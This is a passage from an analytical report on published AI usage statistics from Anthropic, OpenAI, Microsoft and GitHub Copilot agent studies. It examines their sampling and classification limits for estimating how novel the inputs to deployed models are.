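| Report | Consumer sample | API sample |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 million Free and Pro conversations, 4–11 August 2025 | 1 million records from August 2025 |
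| January 2026 | 1 million Free, Pro and Max conversations, 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million records from the same week |
| March 2026 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million records from the same week, including Claude Code |
| June 2026 | Chat and Cowork conversations, sampled every day in a period that includes April and May 2026 | Sampled every day and published by month |

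The 2025 chat samples cover only individual plans, so they leave out people who use Claude through an employer's Team or Enterprise plan. The API samples don't fill this gap, because they mostly record what companies' software sends to Claude. Appel and colleagues also left out chats that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. Some scripted use remained, and a notable fraction of the traffic from Utah may have come from coordinated abuse, though the researchers think it did not drive their results.

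The API samples cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic. They leave out requests made through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, which also sell access to Claude. The omission could matter, because firms that already keep their data with Amazon or Google have a good reason to buy Claude there too. The customers in the August 2025 sample accounted for only about half of Anthropic's direct API use.

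Anthropic's two agent products, Claude Code for coding and Cowork for other long tasks, complicate comparisons over time. In the March report, Anthropic included Claude Code in the API sample, and it had grown to a large share of that sample. In June, Anthropic separated Claude Code from the rest of the API and combined Cowork with ordinary chats. An apparent change in API use between the two reports could therefore come from moving Claude Code. The June figures for "Claude conversations" also mix quick questions with jobs that may run for hours.

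Daily sampling also showed that use varies with the date and the day of the week. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. The earlier samples each cover a full week, so they include a weekend, but none includes the mid-April tax deadline.

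In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Index page still listed its last update as 26 June, so the June report remains the latest.

### The ten most common tasks

Anthropic tracks concentration by adding up the shares of the ten most common O*NET tasks:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API | No data | 28% | 32% | 33% |

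In November, the most common task in both chats and API traffic was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6 per cent of chats and about 10 per cent of API records. The main text of the June report covers types of output instead and gives no new top-ten figure.

Use is spread thinly beyond the top ten tasks. Appel and colleagues found that the least-used 80 per cent of tasks accounted for 12.7 per cent of chats and 10.5 per cent of API records. One of their charts covers 2,054 API tasks. If those were all the API tasks, the least-used 80 per cent would be about 1,640 tasks, which accounted for some 105,000 of the million records, an average of 64 each.

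Anthropic gives several reasons for the fall on Claude.ai in February. Programmers were moving to Claude Code, taking coding out of the chats. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because many students were on holiday. The sample week also overlapped with Super Bowl advertisements that brought in many first-time users. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent, with some of the growth in questions about sports results and the weather. Chats therefore became more varied but probably not more novel, since people have asked such questions online for decades, even if the answers are newer than the pretraining corpus.

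Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical work's share of Claude.ai use fell by 18 per cent between August and February, while its share of API use rose by 14 per cent. The fall on Claude.ai is easy to miss because the published share of conversations was 34 per cent in the January report and 35 per cent in the March report, but the March figure uses a newer version of the occupation codes.

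Concentration also depends on what counts as one record. Someone who asks for a login page in a chat produces one conversation with one label. In Claude Code, the same request might lead to twenty API calls to read files, write code and fix failed tests. The request then counts twenty times, spread over several tasks. Anthropic thinks this is why the top-ten share of API traffic stayed roughly flat in February even though more coding came in.

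Near-duplicate tasks in the O*NET list have a similar effect. Two of its tasks begin with modifying existing software to correct errors. Between early 2025 and August, one rose from 2.5 to 3.8 per cent of chats and the other fell from 4.8 to 2.7 per cent. Their combined share changed much less, from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent. If O*NET had listed them as one task, the top ten would have had room for another task and a larger total share. A change of one or two points in the top-ten share, like the rise from 23 to 24 per cent, therefore means very little.

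### How API traffic differs from chats

The January report has the most detailed comparison, from the November samples:

| Measure | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
| Education and library tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media tasks, including much writing | 11% | 6% |
| Related to work | 46% | 74% |
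| Automated | 45% | About 75% |
| Estimated time for a person to do the task without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Successful, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |

The office work in API traffic is often routine. Anthropic lists writing cold sales emails (0.47 per cent of records), drafting replies to business emails (0.28 per cent) and sorting emails under fixed labels (0.23 per cent). Companies probably send many of these requests from templates that repeat the same instructions and insert a different email each time. A novelty study should score the instructions and the inserted emails separately, as with WildChat's templates.

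Part of the gap between the columns comes from how Anthropic records the traffic. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, but an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, with nothing to link it to earlier requests. The API's lower success rate and shorter tasks may therefore be partly due to Claude sometimes judging only part of an exchange.

API traffic also has long inputs, which task shares don't show. Appel and colleagues found that, across tasks, average output length rose 0.38 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in average input length. At that rate, a task with twice the input has only about 1.3 times the output (2^0.38). Shares of output tokens would therefore underweight requests with a lot of background material, which are the most likely to contain a company's private documents.

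### How Anthropic judges automation

Claude sorts each record into one of five patterns. Two count as automation:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task with little further discussion, such as putting a document into a particular format.
- **Feedback loop:** the user mostly passes back results, such as the next error message from a script.

The other three count as augmentation, in which Claude supports the user's own work:

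- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude refine something together, such as a marketing plan.
- **Learning:** the user asks for an explanation.
- **Validation:** the user asks Claude to check finished work.

A record can also fit none of these. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations, they agreed with Claude's choice in 90.7 per cent of them. But the line between the groups is not very clear. In June, Anthropic illustrated a feedback loop with a user who has an email edited and then asks for a more casual version. This looks much like Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration, in which a user calls a draft marketing plan a good start and asks for concrete metrics.

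In August 2025, 77 per cent of API records were automated and 12 per cent augmented. On Claude.ai, the automated share was 49 per cent in August and 45 per cent in November, but Anthropic had also switched to a newer model to classify the chats. When Appel and colleagues had an older model classify the August chats, the automated share was 45 per cent instead of 49, so changing the classifier can move the share by as much as it fell between August and November.

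The API figure is high partly because it is based on single exchanges, and back-and-forth is hard to see in one prompt and one response. Most of the gap between API and chat use is probably still real, because automated tasks such as sorting invoices don't need a conversation.

Automation in API traffic then fell sharply between November and February, probably because Claude Code made up more of the sample. Programmers often ask it for changes or explanations, which count as augmentation, while requests from an email-sorting script count as automation. Claude Code use could be more automated than chats and still lower the API average. If this explanation is right, the fall doesn't mean that companies had begun to supervise their other automated work more closely.

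Neither figure measures novelty. A directive request can be highly unusual, and people can spend an hour refining a perfectly standard cover letter.

### Tasks that had appeared before

In the March report, Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, and that there were far fewer new tasks than in November. Across all the samples so far, the proportion of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks seen on Claude barely changed from 49 per cent.

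This is evidence that the same uses recur, because many new tasks could have appeared. The November sample of Claude.ai contained just over 3,000 of the more than 19,000 tasks on the list. Many of the others involve physical work, but they also include plenty of office and professional tasks. Few of these appeared in February, even though Claude had many new users by then.

Repeated sampling explains part of the result, however. Anthropic's privacy rules hide any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts, so a rare task may appear in one sample and not in the next. If a task averages λ conversations per sample and the conversations are independent, the chance that it reaches 15 is

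P(X ≥ 15) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 14. For a task that averages exactly 15, the chance is about 53 per cent, ignoring the rule about accounts. In a second sample, only 53 per cent of such tasks would have appeared before. In a fifth sample, about 95 per cent would have appeared in at least one of the previous four. February's sample was the fifth in the series, so the number of new tasks should have fallen even if people's requests had not changed at all.

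Labelling errors can also make rare tasks look more common than they are. In a sample of one million conversations, a task with a 6 per cent share accounts for 60,000. If Claude mislabels one in a thousand of these as a particular rare task, that task gets 60 conversations, four times the minimum, and would appear in every report even if no user had asked for it.

A more basic limit is that O*NET contains only tasks that people already did in their jobs when the Department of Labor compiled it. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture new ones. For example, someone might ask Claude to find out why one member of a team of AI agents has stopped answering the others. Few people had this problem before 2024, and Claude would probably classify the request as correcting errors in software.

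After Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025 and a research mode in April, the share of chats labelled as searching electronic sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 per cent, and the share labelled as internet and library research rose from 0.003 to 0.27 per cent. People were asking for something Claude could not do before, and it appeared in the data as growth in two existing tasks. Changes in shares can reveal a new use like this if someone looks into the cause. A count of previously seen tasks would miss it because both tasks had already appeared, even though 0.003 per cent is only 30 conversations in a sample of one million.

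New kinds of request might also end up among the records that get no task label. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists these as "none" if no task matched, and as "not_classified" if Anthropic removed them for privacy or could not sort them. Their share is uncertain. For the November samples, one chapter of the January report puts computer and mathematical work at 46 per cent of API records and 34 per cent of chats, while another gives 52 and 36 per cent. The larger figures probably leave out the unlabelled records. If so, roughly 12 per cent of API records and 6 per cent of chats had no label. These would include small talk and tasks too rare to publish as well as anything new, so their number alone is a poor guide to how many requests were new.

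Anthropic also publishes clusters of requests derived from the traffic itself. These can reveal kinds of request that O*NET lacks, but they have a higher privacy threshold. In the September 2025 report, a cluster needed at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts, compared with 15 conversations from five accounts for an O*NET task. In a sample of one million conversations, a new kind of request would need a share of 0.05 per cent to form its own cluster, over thirty times the minimum for an O*NET task.

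The March report names automated sales outreach and automated trading as two API uses that had at least doubled in three months. Anthropic found them by looking for O*NET tasks that had grown quickly and appeared at least 300 times. This method works for known tasks that become popular, but it isn't designed to find requests that match no O*NET task.

For a novelty estimate, recurrence means that the kinds of work covered by the shares (π_s) are fairly stable. It doesn't show how novel the requests within each kind are on average (n_s). Even if every debugging request in February had involved code unlike anything in the corpus, Anthropic would still have found that debugging had appeared before.

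### Complexity, autonomy and type of output

Since January 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude estimate several properties of each record, including how long the task would take a person, how many years of education someone would need to understand the prompt, and whether Claude succeeded. Another measure, autonomy, is how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Autonomy differs from automation because a request to translate a paragraph into French, for example, is automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

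These measures separate requests that share a label. A debugging task could mean fixing one line or reorganising a whole program, and the estimated time would distinguish the two. A researcher could use these measures to divide each O*NET task into easier and harder requests before combining its share with novelty scores from a public log. Dividing tasks this way would reduce the error if the log contained too many easy requests. Anthropic trusts the estimates to show which tasks are harder than others, but warns against treating them as exact.

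Difficulty is a poor measure of a task's novelty. Proving a standard theorem may take a student hours and require years of education, but the web has many copies of the proof. A simple question about a family's unusual heating system may have no close match anywhere. Failure isn't a reliable sign of novelty either, because Claude also fails at long but ordinary tasks, and Claude itself judges whether it succeeded.

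The June report added a classifier that sorts conversations by the main thing Claude produces, using more than 30 types. Anthropic found that 17 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations produced an explanation, 15 per cent a document or report, and 11 per cent guidance. These types capture differences that job tasks don't, such as whether a conversation about marketing produced advice or a finished article. But they are another fixed list, and they describe Claude's answer rather than the user's input.

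The autonomy score is the most useful measure of how the model's inputs are changing. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. After that prompt, most of the model's input probably comes from files, tools and its own drafts. Anthropic counts the tokens in these sessions, but the Index doesn't measure how familiar their contents are.

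## ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot: use at home and at work

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish their conversations, but its researchers have published figures on how usage divides among tasks, both for people with their own accounts and for people whose employers pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. Microsoft has published similar figures for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use mostly at work.

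### People with their own ChatGPT accounts

The main study of the first group is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 working paper by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the paper, describes a random sample of 1.58 million messages sent from May 2024 to July 2025 in more than 1.1 million conversations. All came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (Orland, 2025) notes that the sample excludes the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. The sample can therefore include a letter that a lawyer drafts on a personal account, but not one drafted on the firm's account.

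OpenAI has continued the study with Signals, a series of published figures that begins in July 2024. *Download data and methodology*, the guide to an early release, lists further exclusions: people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and banned or deactivated accounts. Excluding people who opted out probably affects the novelty of the inputs most. People who handle confidential material have an obvious reason to opt out, so the sample is likely to contain less private text than consumer ChatGPT as a whole. Everyone in the sample lets OpenAI train on their messages, so later models may already have seen some of these inputs.

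No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and then a language model labelled each message by topic, whether it was for work, and what the user wanted. The model's input included up to ten earlier messages for context, but only the first 5,000 characters of each message, so a question typed below a long pasted contract may have been cut off.

David Deming, one of the economists, writes on his blog forklightning that the team adapted its 24 topics from a classifier that OpenAI's researchers already used. The most common topic was "specific information", which means looking up facts.

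To check the labels, the researchers compared them with people's judgements of WildChat conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, objects that the check used only 149 conversations and that the people often disagreed with each other. The criticism is fair, because the sample has only about six conversations per topic, and if the model had agreed with people 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error would be more than 6 percentage points either way. The check is weakest for requests for advice, which are one of ChatGPT's most common uses but make up a much smaller share of WildChat.

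### What they ask for, and how it has changed

"Practical guidance" was the largest group of topics in the 2025 study. It includes how-to advice, help with schoolwork and workout tips, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Together with writing and information-seeking, it made up nearly 80 per cent of use. By June 2025, 73 per cent of use was unrelated to work.

The latest release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), runs to September 2026. The table combines figures from three news reports on the release: Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

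| Share of consumer use | 2025 study | Signals, October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | About 20% |
| Related to work | 27% (June 2025) | 32.2% |

Within Signals, work use fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent. The last row seems to show that it grew, but the two columns aren't comparable because the researchers sampled differently. The 2025 study sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. Signals, at least in the early release, sampled messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. If 27 per cent of conversations are for work, and these average eight messages while personal ones average six, work's share of messages is 33 per cent. A modest difference in length would be enough to produce the apparent rise.

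Comparing releases of Signals can also mislead. Southern reports a smaller increase in information-seeking in the new data than in earlier data.

Writing fell from 34 to 21 per cent of requests after July 2024. Since people write more at work, part of the fall could reflect the growth of personal use. The Signals figures that Ma and colleagues used for their Australian comparison allow a rough check. Work made up 37.3 per cent of all messages, and writing made up 39.6 per cent of work messages and 28.1 per cent of all messages, so writing was about 21 per cent of personal messages. At those rates, the drop in work's share from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent would have lowered writing's share by less than 4 of the roughly 13 points it fell. Most of the fall must therefore have happened within work use, personal use or both.

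Deming reports that more than two thirds of the growth in personal use of ChatGPT came from people sending relatively more personal messages the longer they used it. An old log can therefore be out of date even for the people whose conversations it contains. On Bing Copilot, however, Hicke and Tomlinson found that new users with different habits caused most of the change in use.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that after six months, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, out of 53 categories. This is a running total, so it can't fall, and a task tried only once still counts. Still, it suggests that a log containing mostly people's first conversations, as WildChat's later data may, will miss some of what they do later.

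OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49 per cent of messages in the 2025 study as "asking" for information or advice and 40 per cent as "doing", or requesting a finished output. A third category, "expressing", covers views and feelings shared without a request. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that "doing" was more than twice as common at work as outside it. The difference matters for novelty because someone who wants a document edited has to supply it, while someone with a question may type only a sentence.

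Some consumer traffic is hard to score for novelty with methods designed for text. Multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, had reached 7.8 per cent of messages by mid-2026. Just over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, so searching a mostly English corpus would miss many close matches to their messages.

Coding help made up only 4.6 per cent of requests in the October release, partly because Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably under-represent business and technical use. It also warns in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that they understate educational use.

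### Organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji and colleagues' August 2026 study of ChatGPT Enterprise partly fills this gap. To analyse tasks, the researchers used a model to sort 8,696,657 messages from 973 organisations into 60 categories. They evaluated the model on an internal set of ChatGPT conversations labelled by people and models, but they don't report the model's accuracy.

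The researchers measured each organisation's use about six months (26 weeks) after it signed up. The task labels begin on 30 October 2025 and the data end in March 2026, so the organisations in the task figures must have signed up between about May and September 2025. The figures therefore leave out organisations that signed up in 2024, whose staff have had the most time to find unusual uses.

More than half of active users asked for documentation or technical writing at least once in the week, and nearly half asked for help with digital technology. Large shares also drafted messages, looked up facts or asked for an overview of a topic. The messages users sent were concentrated in fewer subjects than the users themselves, with documentation, help with digital technology and message drafting making up much of the volume. Many users asked about legal questions, tax and finance, or market research,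 but they sent relatively few messages on these subjects. A novelty estimate that counts messages would therefore give these subjects less weight than one that counts users.

The charts show the 12 largest categories and combine the remaining 48 under "all other task classifications". Chatterji and colleagues rightly take this substantial remainder as evidence of a long tail of activities that don't fit neatly into the main categories, but those activities aren't necessarily novel. The full list includes beauty, cooking and spirituality, which are unlikely to be among the 12 largest at work and are very familiar subjects on the web. If the researchers had shown 20 categories instead of 12, the remainder would have shrunk without any change in what people asked.

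A new kind of request might not be in the remainder. The model has to give every message exactly one label, so it could put such a request under documentation or another large category. The appendix lists 53 of the 60 categories, and none of them is a catch-all. If one of the other seven is, its share would be much more useful for studying novelty than the size of the remainder.

The firms that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are also unusual. The researchers compared US public companies that had adopted it with those that had not:

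| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

This comparison uses a separate sample, and the 973 organisations in the task analysis may include private or non-American ones. "Non-adopters" may use AI from other companies. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the enterprise figures poorly represent AI use at small firms. Companies with large research budgets probably have more unpublished technical text, so their requests may be more novel than those of a typical business.

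Output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, so task shares from that winter could soon be out of date. The study also leaves out personal accounts, software that companies build on OpenAI's API, and other companies' models. Someone who uses a personal account at the office counts towards Signals instead.

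### Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat

Counts and colleagues studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into software many offices already use. Their main sample contains 175,274 prompts sent by free and paying users from 16 to 22 February 2026. They estimate that 82 to 89 per cent of use was for work and about 10 per cent was personal.

Almost 60 per cent of the prompts were requests for information or for changes to existing content. Text editing made up nearly a quarter of the prompts, and general questions about a tenth. A little over 2 per cent were for casual conversation or entertainment, and about 8 per cent were ambiguous or fell under "other".

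The mix of prompts varies a great deal by job. Requests to refine content made up 17 per cent of prompts from people in software and IT, but 38 per cent from people in property. Programming help made up 20 per cent of prompts in software and IT and close to zero in property. The overall figures therefore depend on which professions use Copilot.

Usage patterns also change over time. Between June and September 2025, information requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot fell from 38 to 33 per cent of prompts, and content refinement rose from under 22 to 28.5 per cent. Counts and colleagues suggest that people were moving from using the chat as a search engine to using it to draft and polish text. On consumer ChatGPT, writing has become less common since 2024. The periods and categories differ, but using one product's trend to update figures for the other would be risky.

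The study excludes educational institutions, data kept within the EU, and Copilot features that work directly inside a document or inbox, such as Outlook's email thread summaries. It includes the chat pane beside a Word document. Excluding the document and inbox features probably removes a great deal of private text, because the model receives every message in a thread it summarises, even if the user types nothing.

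In a second analysis, the researchers matched 105,000 conversations to the 332 O*NET work activities, and 169 activities passed their threshold of 0.05 per cent. They set the threshold to avoid counting activities that the classifier had detected by mistake. In a sample of this size, an activity could occur in a few dozen conversations and still be missing from the results. For example, in a smaller analysis of three industries, "Negotiate contracts or agreements" is missing from the banking results, although at least one banker very likely asked Copilot for help with a negotiation.

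Ma and colleagues found 249 of the 332 activities in only 21,406 work-related WildChat conversations. They counted any activity that appeared even once, so their total includes rare uses and mistakes, and doesn't show that WildChat's users did more varied work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) gives consumer ChatGPT figures from October 2026 for 165 activities. That is close to Microsoft's 169, but it would be a mistake to read much into the similarity without knowing how OpenAI chose the activities.

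Many conversations also seem to match no activity on the user's side. Each matched conversation adds a total of one to the counts, but the counts for users' goals add up to only 70,068 of the 105,000 conversations. The 163 activities below the threshold could account for at most about 8 per cent of conversations, so they explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest may be personal chats, vague requests, or work that O*NET doesn't describe. Only the last group would suggest a new kind of task, and the published figures don't separate it from the others.

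### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar text

As well as the web, Copilot can draw on an organisation's files, emails and meeting transcripts, very little of which appears in public logs. Suppose an engineer opens a report in Word and asks Copilot to "Shorten this for the board". Many near copies of that request exist online, but the report might explain why a supplier's valve keeps failing at one factory, using part numbers, project code names and abbreviations that nobody outside the company has seen. Microsoft's researchers would count the prompt as editing text, a very ordinary task, although nearly everything the model has to read is private.

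The novelty of the whole input depends on how much of it is the request and how much is the attached text. If T_r and T_a are their lengths in tokens, and n_r and n_a are their novelty scores, the average per token is

n = (T_r n_r + T_a n_a) / (T_r + T_a)

If the engineer's typed request has 10 tokens and a score of 0.1, and the report has 2,990 tokens and a score of 0.6, the token-weighted average is just under 0.6. That average is the relevant figure, rather than the request's 0.1, because the deployment distribution includes everything the model receives, including the report the engineer didn't type.

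In the study, about a third of information-seeking prompts were about the user's own company. If information-seeking makes up between a quarter and a third of all prompts, roughly one prompt in ten is a question that probably can't be answered from a public corpus. Editing and summarising could add many more prompts that depend on company material, but Counts and colleagues don't report how often users attached it.

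But private text isn't necessarily very novel. Business writing is repetitive, and the web has plenty of reports about faulty equipment, so an embedding search would probably find close neighbours for the engineer's report. The part numbers would make the report harder for a model to predict, but they might hardly affect how the model should shorten it.

Internal terms can cause the opposite problem. If a company calls its payroll system "Falcon", the question "Why is Falcon late this month?" contains only common words. It could score as familiar on every usual measure, even though the model has to infer a meaning of "Falcon" that isn't in its training data.

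No public sample can be used to measure how much private text adds to novelty. WildChat has some long pasted documents, but its users had agreed to publication. OpenAI and Microsoft have the conversations needed for this measurement but publish only categories and their shares. Combining Microsoft's shares with scores from a public log would not fill the gap, because editing requests in the log may be much less novel than those at work. Microsoft could measure the difference, since its software already processes the conversations in an environment where no person can read them.

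### Categories learned from WildChat

Microsoft's study isn't fully independent of the public logs either. Counts and colleagues learned some of the intent categories from WildChat, then used WildChat conversations to refine the classifier's instructions. They repeatedly showed the classifier examples it had labelled rightly or wrongly, until its accuracy improved. WildChat therefore also influenced where the boundaries between categories lie.

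The bias limits which differences the categories can show. It doesn't carry WildChat's task shares over to Copilot: about a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release asked for fiction, while very few Copilot prompts were for entertainment. But if WildChat's users rarely asked a model to reconcile two sets of meeting minutes, an automated procedure was unlikely to create a category for it. The product managers' suggestions partly correct this, and the final list includes managing meetings, but the managers could suggest only uses they had thought of. A request missing from both sources would end up under the nearest familiar heading or among the 8 per cent labelled ambiguous or "other", so the published shares would make workplace requests look more familiar than they are.

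OpenAI's consumer study relies less on WildChat, because the researchers used the log to check their labels but took the topics from elsewhere. If both classifiers do badly on requests that are rare in WildChat, the two companies' figures could still agree and both be wrong. Anthropic has already found that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

The O*NET analysis is a partial check on Microsoft's results, because the Department of Labor wrote the categories to describe jobs, not chatbot conversations. Editing written material is also the most common activity in this analysis, at 22 per cent of what users wanted done. That is close to its share in the intent analysis, so WildChat's influence is unlikely to explain why editing ranks so high.

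## Codex and SWE-chat: records of coding agents

A chatbot's input is mostly what a person typed or pasted. A coding agent takes a request and then works in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a command that opens a file or runs a test, and the software adds the result to the prompt. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. By then it may have read many files, command results and error messages that the user never saw.

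### One short session

In an invented example, a developer who runs an online shop asks an agent to fix the order page, which shows yesterday's date to customers in Auckland. Once the agent has done so, the developer asks it to save the change to the project's history. The model runs ten times:

| Model call | New input | In a chat log? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request to fix the date | Yes |
| 2 | A list of files that handle dates | No |
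| 3 | The contents of one file | No |
| 4 | Confirmation of an edit to that file | No |
| 5 | An error message from a failed test | No |
| 6 | The contents of the test file | No |
| 7 | Confirmation of an edit to the test | No |
| 8 | A report that all tests passed | No |
| 9 | The request to save the change | Yes |
| 10 | The output of the command that saved it | No |

A chat log would have captured two of the ten inputs. Of the other eight, three are text that was already in the project, and five exist only because of what the agent did. The error message, for example, appeared because the agent's first edit broke a test.

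Real sessions follow the same pattern. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million US sessions from one week in June 2026. The sessions used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Copilot chatbots discussed earlier. The median session had three user messages, 15 model calls and 13 tool calls. Across all sessions, the agent's own loop started 87 per cent of the model calls, and users started the rest.

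One request led to 36 model calls and 35 tool calls because the agent kept running into errors and trying again. A chat log would have left out all 35 tool results. About 9 per cent of requests led to long retry loops like this. Another 20 per cent involved no tools, and a chat log would have recorded nearly everything in those.

### Repeated text and the agent's own text

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows with the conversation because each call includes what came before. In the invented session, the model reads the first request ten times and the error message six times. Over the ten calls, it reads the ten inputs a total of 55 times.

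On GitHub Copilot, the median model call had a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an output of 247. On average, 48 per cent of the prompt was conversation history and 28 per cent was tool calls and their results. The system's standing instructions made up 14 per cent, and project instructions and other context made up the rest.

Very little of this text is new at each step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. The models read 54.9 billion input tokens, but its figures imply that only about 1 per cent of these were appearing for the first time. An embedding of the whole prompt would therefore barely change from one call to the next, even if the new part was a very strange error message. Scoring each piece of text once, when it first enters the session, would work better. This would be difficult with Anthropic's API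 samples, because they don't link calls from the same session.

The agent's own writing needs separate treatment because a model usually predicts its own text well. Including the agent's earlier messages and code would therefore lower the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the session could look familiar even if the project was unlike anything in the pretraining corpus. When a prompt nears the model's length limit, the software also replaces older parts with a shorter version, often a summary. This happened in 7.8 per cent of GitHub Copilot sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44 per cent of all tokens.

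Agent logs also go out of date in a way that chat logs do not. The opening prompts in an old chat log are still real requests when a new model answers them, but most of an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions. A better model might fix the date without breaking the test, and would then never receive the error message. The inputs in an old agent log may therefore differ from those a newer model would receive on the same task.

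### How much people use Codex

OpenAI's Signals figures for consumer ChatGPT leave out Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, fill part of this gap. They compared people on personal plans, people on Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff, using software to classify requests so that no researcher had to read them. These figures cover the 28 days up to 11 June 2026:

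| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex, among users of either product | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

These shares imply that the average individual Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens on Codex as the average individual ChatGPT user did on ChatGPT. In organisations, the average Codex user generated roughly 8 to 10 times as many. Codex probably accounts for an even larger share of input text than of output, since agents reread long prompts and write little at each step.

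Counting tokens instead of users also makes a large difference within a single occupation. The average engineer in the organisations studied generated 26.8 per cent of their tokens on Codex. When Johnston and colleagues added up all the engineers' tokens, Codex's share was 88.3 per cent, because a minority of engineers used it very heavily.

The uses of Codex and ChatGPT also overlap. In the week before 11 June, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns. Some Codex use is therefore ordinary conversation, and some ChatGPT use involves web pages or program output that the user did not type.

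Most Codex requests were about software, including writing, understanding and checking code and managing the systems that run it. OpenAI's staff also used Codex for research, recruiting, sales and other work. They have unlimited access and unusual expertise, so their use may show how other companies will use Codex in the future, but it is a poor guide to how those companies use it now.

The published task shares exclude requests that the classifier labelled "other", which could have helped researchers look for new kinds of request.

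The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one "skill", a set of saved instructions that an agent can reuse, rose from 5.4 to 26.6 per cent between 1 March and 11 June. As with WildChat's templates, a novelty study should score these repeated instructions separately from the files, which change each time.

### Requests worth eight hours of work

To find out whether people were giving Codex larger jobs, Johnston and colleagues gave the text of a conversation to gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it how many minutes of active work an experienced person would need to complete the request without AI, and told it to ignore waiting time, approvals and the time the agent took.

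The conversations came from a random 0.1 per cent of individual accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The sample therefore excludes companies, as well as individuals who opted out. Data for February and March 2026 are incomplete.

In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of active users in the sample sent at least one request that the model estimated would take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. For requests of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4 to 70.2 per cent.

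These are shares of users, and the share of requests could be far lower. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is an eight-hour job and that requests are independent. Someone who sends 21 requests in a month has a 2.1 per cent chance of sending at least one such job:

1 − 0.999^21 ≈ 0.021

Someone who sends 296 requests has a 25.6 per cent chance. Heavier use could therefore explain the whole rise only if people had begun to send about 14 times as many requests. Heavier use probably contributed, but it seems more likely that people also began to ask for larger jobs. The mix of users changed as well, since the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June.

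The researchers tested the time estimates on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of each problem's five fastest solvers, and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. This is reasonable evidence that the model's estimates separate easy programming problems from hard ones. But Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, so the test provides little evidence that the estimates can separate a six-hour job from a ten-hour one in a large, unfamiliar project. The upward trend is therefore more reliable than the exact share above eight hours.

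The largest requests tend to come first in a conversation. In May, the opening request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. A sample of only opening requests would therefore overstate the size of typical Codex requests.

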